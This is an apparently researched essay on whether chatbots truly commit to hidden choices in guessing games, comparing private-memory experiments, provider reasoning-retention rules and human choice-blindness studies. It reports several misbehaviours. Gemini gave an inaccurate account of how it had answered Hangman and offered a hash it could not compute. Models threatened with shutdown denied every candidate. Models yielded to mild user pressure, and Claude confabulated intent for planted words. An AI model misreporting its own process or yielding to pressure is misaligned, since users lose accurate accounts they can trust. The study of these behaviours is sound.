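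Training can still produce a real dispositional commitment. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 21 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it that Cywiński and colleagues built in 2025. Each version had extra training to give clues about one target word, such as "gold" or "book", and to answer questions about it without ever writing it. The 2026 study looked for the word in activations at two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, where the word never occurs. It ran the original model on the same transcripts and kept the groups of activations that appeared only in the altered version. It then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each group.

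In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one group had the secret word among its four closest matches, and in 12 it was the closest. The count is somewhat generous, because one successful group is enough, and a researcher who didn't know the word would have to decide which group to trust. But the original model read the same clues, and the comparison with it makes it unlikely that the clues alone explain the result. These models hold a secret that no conversation contains, though the people who trained each model chose it and it stays the same from one conversation to the next.

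Such models are evidence against a further claim by Jahrens and Martinetz. They argue that, even if fixed leanings counted as thoughts, a model still couldn't settle on one option, because training on text teaches it to match the whole population of speakers. If some people in the training text reveal rock, others paper and others scissors, the best prediction gives each some probability. This describes an ideal base model well, but further training can push nearly all the probability onto one word.

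Whether a disposition counts as a commitment is a philosophical question. The view that best supports calling it one is interpretationism, which the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, having a belief depends on the overall pattern of behaviour and doesn't require a particular internal counterpart, such as a neuron that stands for the belief.

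They name three tests of a good explanation. It should predict accurately, apply to a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. An apple's desire to reach the ground fails as an explanation of its fall, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. A desire for coffee is a good explanation of why a friend buys some, because it also predicts that the friend won't want a fifth cup and may want another tomorrow.

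Lederman and Mahowald don't discuss hidden objects, but the tests are easy to apply to them. For the version of Gemma trained on "gold", the hypothesis that it has gold in mind is easy to use and should hold up across branches and rewordings. For an ordinary chatbot that has just named a kettle, the same hypothesis fits the finished game but fails when someone regenerates the reveal. A rival hypothesis, that the chatbot will name some common object that fits the answers so far, is nearly as easy to use and predicts the branches better. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about ELIZA, an early chatbot. Treating it as a lookup table explains more than attributing beliefs to it, including its blunders, so a person who talked to it for an hour and became sure that it had beliefs would be mistaken.

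One of their own examples resembles the game. They asked GPT-4 to choose any real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe the life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They suggest the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But the early details also fit other revolutionaries, such as the pamphleteer Camille Desmoulins. If the model had no one in mind at the start, the text could have narrowed to Robespierre sentence by sentence, and regenerating everything after the mention of the pamphlet might have produced someone else. An interpretationist would want to see those other continuations before crediting the model with an intention to describe Robespierre.

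Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that not all philosophers accept interpretationism. Anyone who thinks choosing is an event that could have gone another way will find no such event in a model whose training fixed the word beforehand. But a person who thinks of a carrot in every game has still thought of a carrot. This disagreement does little to weaken Shanahan and colleagues' claim about the object, because they were describing chatbots whose reveals vary, and a model whose reveals vary widely has no dispositional commitment either.

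### When does an answer settle?

Several recent studies find that a model's answer becomes predictable well before the model states it. Whether this shows that models commit silently depends on what the studies measured.

Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sums such as whether four numbers add up to an even total, and required a five-line reply that ended in a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they computed how probable the model made each answer as a continuation and took the difference of the logarithms:

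δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They count the model as committed from the first point at which its eventual answer leads by a δ of at least 2, about 88 per cent against 12, and after which that answer never falls behind. This avoids the trap described above because it depends on the probabilities themselves, not on whether a rerun gives the same result.

In three versions of the task, the answer settled on average 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, which appeared after roughly 41 to 54 tokens. In a version that asked which of two sums was larger, the answer settled almost at the start of the reply, 31 tokens before a verdict that came after about 37. The model was right 84 per cent of the time in that version, and in eight of the wrong replies it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens before the verdict.

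Zhang and colleagues caution that the commitment point is visible only in retrospect and depends on which words the researchers count as a yes or a no. When they altered the activations directly, δ moved, but the final answers rarely changed. They also trained a simple reader to recover δ from the activations. Its correlation was about 0.95 on the prompt wording it had seen but fell to about 0.4 on a new wording. A researcher trying to locate "the chosen object" inside a network would probably meet the same problem.

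Other studies follow longer reasoning. In most of the traces that *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined, a single sentence moved the model from no clear preference to its final answer. The model's confidence was nearly always close to either its starting level or its final one. For one Gemma 4 model, the change often came after only 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The rest of the reasoning made little difference to the answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looked only at mistakes on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and never lost it.

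The results don't all agree. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic and found that stable answers came near the end of the reasoning trace. Models could often give the right answer when researchers asked for it at the beginning, then lost the ability partway through. The paper requires that no wrong answer appear after the commitment point, so it counts a correct answer that later gives way to a wrong one as information that a test can extract, not as a decision. This caution seems right for hidden objects too. If a researcher interrupts a game of twenty questions and finds that "kettle" is the most probable answer, the researcher has learned which way the model leans at that moment, and the next question may change it.

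There is also evidence that some decisions precede the reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies tasks in which a model may use a tool. It looks for a decision in the activations before the reasoning begins, then disturbs that signal to see how the written reasoning changes. The paper cites a 2025 finding that Claude plans the rhyming word of a line of poetry before writing the line. Of these cases, the rhyme is closest to the secret object in twenty questions, because the model chooses the word itself and the word shapes the text before it appears.

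In the sums and the reasoning problems, by contrast, the question already determines the right answer, so a model that settles early on "even" has worked something out rather than chosen it. Twenty questions has no right answer at the start. All of these effects, including the rhyme, also occur within a single reply, whereas a hidden object has to last through many turns.

The point about identical text applies to all of them too. If the activations at the start of a line already favour a particular rhyme, they favour it in every regeneration from that point. To find out when one run diverged from another, a researcher has to resample. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires this, and uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient individual sentences are. The same approach could show when an object was chosen. A researcher would sample many continuations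 from each point in the text and record what proportion end in a kettle. Just after "think of an object", the proportions would be the same in every run. They could begin to differ only after the software had drawn a different token.

In a reasoning trace, such a token may be part of the sentence that settles the answer. If the model writes "I'll go with a kettle" in one run and "a toaster would be good" in another, the two runs have different objects because of the words in their traces. Whether the choice lasts until the reveal depends on whether the software keeps the trace.

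## Do hidden notes and reasoning give a chatbot a real commitment?

Suppose a user types "think of an object", and the model writes its choice in a reasoning trace before it replies. That choice lasts only if the software puts the trace back into the context on later turns.

1. The software draws the words "I'll go with a kettle" one token at a time. Just before the last word, "toaster" was also possible.
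2. The user sees only the reply, "I've thought of something". The software stores the hidden line.
3. The user asks whether the object is alive. The software builds the next context from the visible conversation and the hidden line, and the model gives nearly all the probability to "no".
4. The hidden line is in the context at every later question too, so the answers tend to fit a kettle.
5. When the user asks for the object, nearly all the probability falls on "kettle", and regenerating the reply gives "kettle" again.

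A second run could have drawn "toaster" in step 1 and shown the user the same reply. The two conversations would look identical, but their contexts would differ, so their later answers could differ too. The commitment is therefore specific to each run. The impossibility theorem of Baldelli and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only chatbots whose replies depend solely on the visible conversation. The secret varies between runs because the draw is random. At temperature 0, every run would record the same secret.

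The software can keep the whole reasoning trace, or it can give the model a private notepad to edit. A third option, which Shanahan and colleagues foresaw in their footnote, is for the model to write its choice into the visible chat in code, such as *lfuumf* for "kettle", where each letter is moved one place forward in the alphabet. If the model writes such a note without reasoning first, it makes the choice as it writes. Once the software has drawn "lf", the object's name must begin with "ke", as in kettle, key or kennel, and the next few letters determine which object it is.

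An encoded note needs no special software, but a code simple enough for a model to use unaided is usually simple enough for the user to break. ChatGPT once offered to hide a secret word with spoiler formatting, which covers text until the reader clicks on it, so the word would stay secret only if the user chose not to click.

### Hangman and a simulated patient

Baldelli and colleagues tested retained reasoning and private notepads in two games. In Hangman, the model had to choose an English word privately while a simple program guessed letters. In the other, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and the program asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms from a medical dataset.

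After four turns, the experimenters ran the branching test described earlier on the revealed secret and four alternatives that fitted the game so far. The model counted as self-consistent if it said yes to the revealed secret and no to the rest. A game counted as a failure if the secret had already appeared in the visible chat.

They ran 50 games for each combination of game, model and memory type, at a temperature of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of self-consistent games. Both notepad columns show the version in which the model rewrites the whole notepad at each update, and the retrieval column shows the best of four existing memory systems.

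| Game and model | No private memory | Best retrieval memory | All reasoning kept | Notepad, model decides when to write | Notepad, updated after every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Patient, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
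| Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Patient, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Patient, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

The Hangman scores without private memory, 2 to 12 per cent, are about what luck would give. If only five words fitted the board and a player that had not chosen one in advance treated them as equally likely, it would say yes to the revealed word with probability 0.2 and no to each of the other four with probability 0.8. It would then pass about 8 per cent of its games (0.2 × 0.8⁴).

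Each cell has only 50 games, so small differences mean little. The gap between 98 and 100 per cent is one game, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. When Baldelli and colleagues repeated the Hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B with branches after two, four, six and eight turns, the model passed 94 to 100 per cent of the time with all its reasoning kept, compared with 82 per cent in the main experiment. Without private memory, it still scored between 8 and 18 per cent. The large differences between having and lacking a record are therefore well supported, but the ranking of the better designs is less certain.

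Keeping all the reasoning takes up about ten times as much context as a notepad, which typically held fewer than 100 tokens. Baldelli and colleagues treat the full reasoning as an upper limit on what private memory can achieve, but the notepad scored higher in several cases. In the patient game with GPT-OSS 120B, the notepad scored 96 per cent and the full reasoning scored 54. This may be because a reasoning trace can mention several illnesses before the model chooses one, whereas a note contains only the choice.

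The method of writing the note also made a large difference. In one design, the model had a memory tool and decided when to use it. In the other, the software called the model again after every reply, gave it the dialogue and the private reasoning, and had it update the notepad. In Hangman, Qwen3 32B scored 12 per cent with the optional tool and 92 per cent with the automatic update. The model could evidently use a note once it had one, so the difficulty was in saving the word before the software discarded the reasoning.

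### How the models failed

A model without a record can fail the test in several ways. In what Baldelli and colleagues call over-confirmation, it answers yes to both the revealed secret and another candidate. In state substitution, it answers no to the revealed secret and yes to a different one. In all denial, it answers no to everything. In leakage, the secret appears in the visible chat.

No single failure dominated. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate. GPT-OSS 120B did the same when it played the patient, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. The authors suggest that an uncertain model tends to reject all the candidates rather than invent a secret. The low temperature may be a simpler explanation for much of this. If a model gives "yes" a 20 per cent chance for each of five candidates, a temperature of 0.3 cuts that chance to about 1 per cent, so it will usually answer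 "no" to all five. At a temperature of 1, the same model might reject every candidate much less often.

The patient results are weaker, and no design helped Qwen3 32B, whose best score was 20 per cent. This model often leaked the illness. Baldelli and colleagues attribute the leaks to safety training that favours openness, but they don't test that explanation, and their instructions could also explain the leaks. The Hangman host had to report the pattern, the remaining lives and the guessed letters, whereas the patient could add a running summary of the case after each answer and easily name the illness there by mistake. The instructions also cast the model as both the patient and the attending physician, whose job includes naming illnesses.

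Leakage ruins a guessing game, but it doesn't show that the model failed to stick to its choice. Once an illness is named in the visible chat, it stays in the context and would probably constrain later answers just as effectively as a private note would. The low scores for Qwen3 32B therefore combine two problems, failing to stick to a choice and revealing it.

### Why retrieval memories did not help

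The four retrieval systems, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, store notes about a conversation and fetch the ones that seem relevant to the next message. Baldelli and colleagues printed what each system gave the model just before the branches. In Hangman, Mem0 supplied notes that the user wanted to guess "h" and had asked for six lives. A-Mem returned earlier guesses and the rules. None of these entries contained a secret word, because the word had never appeared in the conversation.

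One notepad read "Secret word: planet", followed by the guessed letters and the current pattern. Another contained the word "puzzle" and the three letters guessed so far. Only the notepad designs stored text that the model had generated privately, so only they could retrieve it later.

Baldelli and colleagues say that the retrieval systems did no better than no private memory. That holds in Hangman, but in the patient game Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 50 per cent. They don't explain the rise. The extra notes about symptoms may have strengthened this model's leaning towards sarcoidosis, and strongly favouring one diagnosis can be enough to pass the test.

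### A word chosen and then lost

In a November 2025 game of Hangman, Gemini 3 chose the word GALAXY in its reasoning on the first turn. By the second turn, the word in its reasoning was JUNGLE, most likely because the app had not passed the earlier reasoning back to the model. Gemini told the user that there was no A, though GALAXY has two.

Baldelli and colleagues played the same opening with ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and with Claude. They then asked all three chatbots whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, and to admit they had no word if they couldn't find one. All three admitted this, as the question suggested, but Gemini's reply was partly wrong. It said that at each guess it had searched for any word that would fit the board, but its summary from the previous turn shows that it answered from one specific word. It described something close to the late player, but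 it had behaved more like a player who picks a new word each turn.

Gemini offered to continue by "mentally" locking in a word such as RHYTHM or SYSTEM, which would have recreated the problem unless the app kept the reasoning this time. It also offered to restart and print a hash, a code that would let the user check the word at the end.

### Do chatbots still discard their reasoning?

Baldelli and colleagues write that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns. That was a fair description in 2025, but the main providers have since changed much of this, at least for developers who use the models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

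In August 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the API removed earlier thinking blocks (Anthropic's name for reasoning traces), so the model didn't see them on later turns. By June 2026, the rule depended on the model. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API keeps earlier thinking blocks by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It removes them for all Haiku models and for earlier Opus and Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, the model that played Hangman.

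In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described a multi-step conversation in which the visible text carries over but the reasoning does not. OpenAI has since made keeping the available reasoning the default for its GPT-5.6 models, while older models still drop it. Developers can choose either behaviour on models that support both, and each response shows which one was used. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning as a supported feature.

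Google sends developers an encrypted record of the model's reasoning with each response. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send these records back with later requests so that the model has the full context across turns. The reasoning survives only if the developer's software does this.

| Provider | Does earlier reasoning reach the model on later turns through the API? |
|---|---|
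| Anthropic | By default for Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | By default for GPT-5.6, but not for older models |
| Google | When the developer sends back the encrypted records |

These rules don't determine what happens in the consumer apps. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that Claude.ai handles thinking blocks for its users, without describing how. Anthropic also notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest material first when the context is full. In a long game of twenty questions, that material includes the opening turn, where the model would have made its choice.

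Saved reasoning can also be lost in ways that could mislead an experimenter. OpenAI drops it when a user switches to a different family of models, so a game that starts on GPT-5.5 and continues on GPT-5.6 loses any secret held in the reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning if someone edits the conversation before it. Deleting the last reply doesn't trigger this, so regenerating a reply is safe. But a researcher who rewrites the opening instruction and replays the rest could delete the hidden choice and then report that the model had never made one.

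Even a fully preserved reasoning trace contains a secret only if the model wrote one down. Many current models reason less on easy requests, and GPT-5.1 displayed no reasoning when it hosted Hangman. If a model replies "I've thought of something" without reasoning first, the software has no record of a secret to preserve.

Twenty questions is therefore a less dependable illustration than it was in 2023. A developer who plays it with a recent model through an API may get the same object in every regeneration because of hidden text in the context.

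### A commitment that the user can check

A user who can't see the notes has to trust that they exist and that nobody has changed them. In the Hangman experiments, the model could rewrite its whole notepad on any turn, so it could have replaced "planet" with "puzzle" after the second guess and then confirmed "puzzle" in every branch. The test would count that as a success because it only compares the reveal with the confirmations.

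The hash that Gemini proposed would make a switch detectable. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to work back to the text or to find two texts with the same string. A checkable game could run as follows:

1. A program chooses a word, say "kettle", and a long random string r.
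2. It computes h = SHA-256("kettle" followed by r), and the chatbot prints h.
3. The software stores the word and r where the model can read them and the user can't.
4. The game proceeds as usual.
5. At the end the chatbot reveals the word and r. The user computes the hash independently and compares it with h.

The random string keeps the word secret. Without it, the user could hash every word in an English dictionary within seconds and look for a match. The hash prevents the chatbot from changing the word, because switching from "kettle" to "toaster" would require finding another string that gives the same h.

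The program matters because SHA-256 involves many exact operations on binary numbers. A language model that tries to write the hash directly will most likely produce a string that looks like a hash but is wrong. Gemini's offer would have been another bluff unless it had a code tool and used it. The user would have discovered this only at the end of the game.

A hash can't replace the private note, either, because it is designed so that nobody, including the model, can recover the word from it. With only h in the context on the next turn, the model would have to improvise its answers, and at the end it couldn't produce a word and a string that passed the check. Even with the note, the hash only lets the user verify the choice of word. The user still has to compare the revealed word with all the answers, since a chatbot could commit to "kettle" and carelessly say that the object has wheels.

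The encrypted reasoning that providers send to developers looks similar but proves less. Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to thinking blocks so that its API can detect altered ones. This protects the provider, but the developer can't read the encrypted reasoning to check which object the model chose.

### Whose commitment is it?

In Hangman, Qwen3 235B was self-consistent in 12 per cent of games without private memory and in 100 per cent with an automatically updated notepad. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so the commitment belongs to the system that includes the network, the stored text and the software that puts the text back into the context, not to the network alone.

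If someone changed "kettle" to "toaster" in the private notes between two turns, the chatbot would very probably answer as though it had chosen a toaster from the start. Shkolnikov's experiments support this prediction, since a choice he planted in the instructions settled the answers just as well as one the model had written. If someone instead replaced the network with another that could read the notes, the chatbot would probably still answer as though it had chosen a kettle, so the commitment seems to lie in the notes rather than in the network.

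In the kept-reasoning design, the model generated the note itself, in that run, and could have generated another. This weakens the objection that the chatbot didn't choose the object, just as an actor who reads a card naming the murderer didn't choose the murderer. The objection is stronger when a program picks the word at random, as it may in the hash procedure, because the system is then committed to an object that the model only found out about.

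### Can a chatbot ignore its own note?

A note changes the probabilities of the next tokens, but the sampling software doesn't force a reply to agree with it. Shkolnikov's models almost always followed a written choice, but their instructions gave them no reason to depart from it. When Marioriyad and colleagues threatened three models with shutdown, two of them often denied every candidate, even though the conversation history contained their selected object.

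Ordinary mistakes can also make a chatbot's answers conflict with its note. GPT-4o mini made such mistakes when it contradicted itself about an object that Huang and colleagues had named in every question. Baldelli and colleagues scored only whether the model confirmed its secret, and they don't report how often its earlier answers about letters were correct for the word on the notepad.

A developer can remove this weakness by having a program run more of the game. In Hangman, a few lines of code can store the word and fill in the letters without error, whatever the network outputs. This is harder in twenty questions, because deciding whether a kettle is "relatively small" or "found in an office" takes the kind of judgement the developer wanted the language model for.

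## Are people's hidden choices more fixed than a chatbot's?

The chatbot in the twenty-questions argument seems strange because we assume a person would pick an object, such as a kettle, at the start and keep it in mind. We can't check this by regenerating a person's answer, as we can with a chatbot, and someone who chose an object only at the end could give the same answers. The main evidence that people choose at the start is that they say so, and psychologists have known for decades that people can be badly wrong about their own choices.

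### Defending a choice they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three of each person's fifteen pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each picture, and he used sleight of hand to slide that card across the table instead of the chosen one. The participant picked it up and explained the choice.

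Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often, but using faces that looked less alike made no difference. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

The explanations for the wrong face were as long, confident and detailed as those for faces people had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation without realizing it is made up. Other participants described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn.

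Preferences for faces are a matter of passing taste, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a stronger patch of glue and came off, exposing reversed versions of the statements next to their ratings. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, including two for which the statement had been reversed.

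Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, mostly right away, and when they did, they usually assumed that they had misread the question. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but participants still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when the original rating was 1 or 9.

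The glued slip was roughly like an edit to a chatbot's private note, since it changed only the record. Shkolnikov's models almost always followed a planted choice, but the people in the park rejected the altered record nearly half the time. They could do so only because they remembered something that was no longer on the page.

### How blind were they?

Other laboratories have repeated the basic finding, though detection rates depend heavily on the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent of those between sad faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then showed them the rejected reply under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They objected to 9 per cent of 200 swaps.

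Whether people object is a poor measure of what they noticed, however. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the task on a computer, swapped eight choices per person, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they showed participants all the pairs and asked which ones the experimenters had swapped.

With colour photographs, 41 participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps. They later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, and they rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Some said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not report.

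Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without mentioning them. The evidence is strong for the photographs but much weaker for black-and-white faces, which the 2005 experiment used. The 23 participants who saw the faces later identified 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. They also wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs, and at that rate they would have picked about six of the 68 by chance. It is also easier to become suspicious of eight swaps on a screen than of three performed in person by a skilled conjuror. Wu's results do give some support to the idea that people notice without saying so, since nine participants who had not objected to any swap could describe the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

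Researchers disagree about how often people know that something is wrong. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people keep track of their choices better than the early experiments suggested, which makes the contrast with a chatbot sharper.

### Explanations without access to causes

Choice blindness grew out of older work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, people offer one that sounds plausible. In their best-known experiment, as Wu recounts it, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist.

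These people had certainly chosen a pair, even though they were wrong about why. Likewise, a player who can't explain why a kettle came to mind may still be thinking of a kettle. Models have similarly been found to give explanations that follow whichever choice has entered the text, and a false explanation from a model is also no evidence that the choice was absent.

People can also reject a choice they did make. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement. People seem to work out what they chose partly from cues such as what they did and what is now in front of them.

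### A dream that nobody dreamed

A more radical suggestion is that the person had nothing to report. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates how this could happen with another party game in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). One guest leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the others a recent dream. The guest must then work out the dream by asking yes-or-no questions and guess from its contents who had it.

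In fact nobody tells a dream, and the others answer by a rule. If the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet, the answer is yes. Otherwise it is no, except that no answer may contradict an earlier one. Suppose the guesser asks, "Is the dream set at sea?" The question ends in *a*, so the answer is yes. "Is there a shark?" and "Does the shark speak?" both end in *k*, so they also get a yes. "Is it set on dry land?" ends in *d*, but a yes would contradict the first answer, so the others say no. The guesser now believes the dream was about a talking shark, although only the guesser thought of one.

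Wheeler's guests needed a word in mind for each answer, but Dennett's need only the alphabet and a memory of their earlier answers. His game also shows why repetition is a weak test of whether a choice is fixed. If the guesser asked the same questions in a new game, the guests would give the same answers, and the dream would look fixed though the guests never chose one. Yet the answers depend on wording, and asking whether the dream was set "on the ocean" would have got a no because that question ends in *n*. A chatbot at temperature 0 can likewise give repeatable answers without having made a hidden choice.

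Dennett uses the game to suggest how a brain could produce dreams and hallucinations. The brain keeps checking its expectations against the senses as usual, but the replies are arbitrary, and a story builds up from the questions. The game shows that a coherent hidden story can form without anyone composing it, but Dennett doesn't claim that people play twenty questions this way.

The psychologist Nick Chater, who has worked with Johansson and Hall on choice blindness, goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He asks what Anna Karenina really wanted when she killed herself. Since she is fictional, there is no fact about this beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that a real Anna who survived and tried to explain herself would be in much the same position, because she would be composing an interpretation on the spot. On his view, people improvise their answers rather than reading them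 off a hidden store of settled beliefs and desires, and they seem consistent because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones.

Choice blindness is a large part of the evidence for this view, and some of it fits very well. Wu cites a follow-up experiment by Johansson, Hall, Chater and others in which people who had accepted a swapped face as the one they had picked went on to favour it in later choices. If a settled preference had been guiding them, the swap shouldn't have changed it. Grassi and colleagues suggest, less radically, that people with a weak preference changed their minds. The two accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment, because a preference weak enough to be changed by one swap is close to no preference.

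Hall and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. If opinions that people fail to defend against reversal were treated as unreal, about half the Swedish population would have no articulated views on the most prominent moral questions of the day. They find that consequence unattractive, and suggest that some of the apparent blindness may be openness to the other side.

### What a person keeps between questions

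If Chater is right about preferences, someone asked for their favourite film might be much like the late player, with several films that fit what they have said before and no fact about which is their favourite until they answer. The same person could still think of a kettle for a game of twenty questions, because picking an object is a deliberate act and people can silently repeat the word until somebody guesses it. In Chater's account, people who improvise their preferences also rely on memory to stay consistent.

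Two people who have given identical answers in twenty questions may be thinking of different objects, such as a kettle and a toaster, and what each remembers will affect the next answer. A person can therefore commit to an object in a particular game without writing it down. A bare chat has no such commitment, because games with identical transcripts can't contain different choices. The nearest thing in a chatbot is a reasoning trace that the software keeps.

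The choice-blindness experiments contain evidence of this private record. The participant who praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face was drawing on something that was not in the picture. Wu found the same with text. Some people who never objected to the swap justified their choice with points that appeared only in the reply they had originally picked. In all of these experiments, the experimenter saw the person's original choice, since otherwise there would be nothing to swap. They show that a later report can differ from an earlier choice. None of them asked people to choose an object in secret, so they can't show how often a human player forgets the object, changes it or never picks one.

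Human players surely do all of these things at times. A child may announce "I've got one" before having one. Even an honest adult has usually decided less than it seems. Someone thinking of a kettle may not decide its size until asked whether it is bigger than a football. Because the player chooses the object in advance but improvises its details, a human game often mixes the early player and the late one.

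A closer human counterpart to a bare chat would be a player who lost all memory after every answer and read the transcript before giving the next. Such a player might sincerely choose an object each time, but choose a kettle early in the game and a toaster by the end.

### Telling a model that it chose the other one

Wu gave fifteen models a version of the choice-blindness test. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then told it calmly that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent.

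On these figures, most models seem to notice swaps far more often than people do. But the conversation still contained both replies, along with the model's choice and its reasons, whereas Wu's human participants saw only the swapped reply. People who could reread a written record of their choice would also catch nearly every swap.

Wu therefore reran the test without the reasons, so the first answer was only a label. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, and the abstract's claim that blindness rises "to over 50%" comes from this one model. Six models still detected nearly every false claim. The models that accepted false claims did so even though the label was still in their context.

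Mild pressure had a larger effect than a false claim. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4 per cent when Wu correctly stated the model's choice, said that the other reply was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. This result shows a willingness to agree with the user, but it is little evidence of whether a model can keep track of its choice.

Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it in the prompt. This tendency almost vanished when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to a different language model. People have a memory of having chosen, however fallible, but in this experiment the models' tendency to keep an answer depended mostly on the prompt's statement of whose answer it was.

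### Did the model mean to say it?

In all of these tests the model's earlier answer was its own. Researchers can also write a reply for a model, which is called prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, describes a test that used prefilling. The experimenters showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it had been an accident.

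A model could get this right by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To find out whether it also relied on its earlier processing, the experimenters added a pattern representing "bread" to the network's activations for the sentence, before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a story about why it had come to mind. Adding a different word's pattern, or adding the "bread" pattern after the planted word, did not have this effect. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

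This is a kind of choice blindness in reverse, since the experimenters left the false outcome alone and altered the apparent intention. The result suggests that the model's answer depends partly on what the network had been about to produce, not only on the visible text. According to the paper, such abilities are unreliable and the mechanism might be shallow. The intention here is also only a prediction of the next word, not a choice specific to that run.

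In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise planted replies to questions of taste, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then planted text that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied having written the planted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where it was planted, and never disowned its own text. With a more detailed prompt, it detected planted reasoning in up to 95 per cent of cases.

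Wang and colleagues planted a complete earlier answer in favour of blockbusters and asked Opus 4.5 for a final decision. In 28 per cent of cases, the model returned to its usual preference while still describing the planted answer as its own. People do something similar when their choice is secretly swapped and they justify the original one without noticing. To do this, the model needs only a disposition to prefer one answer, not a memory of choosing it.

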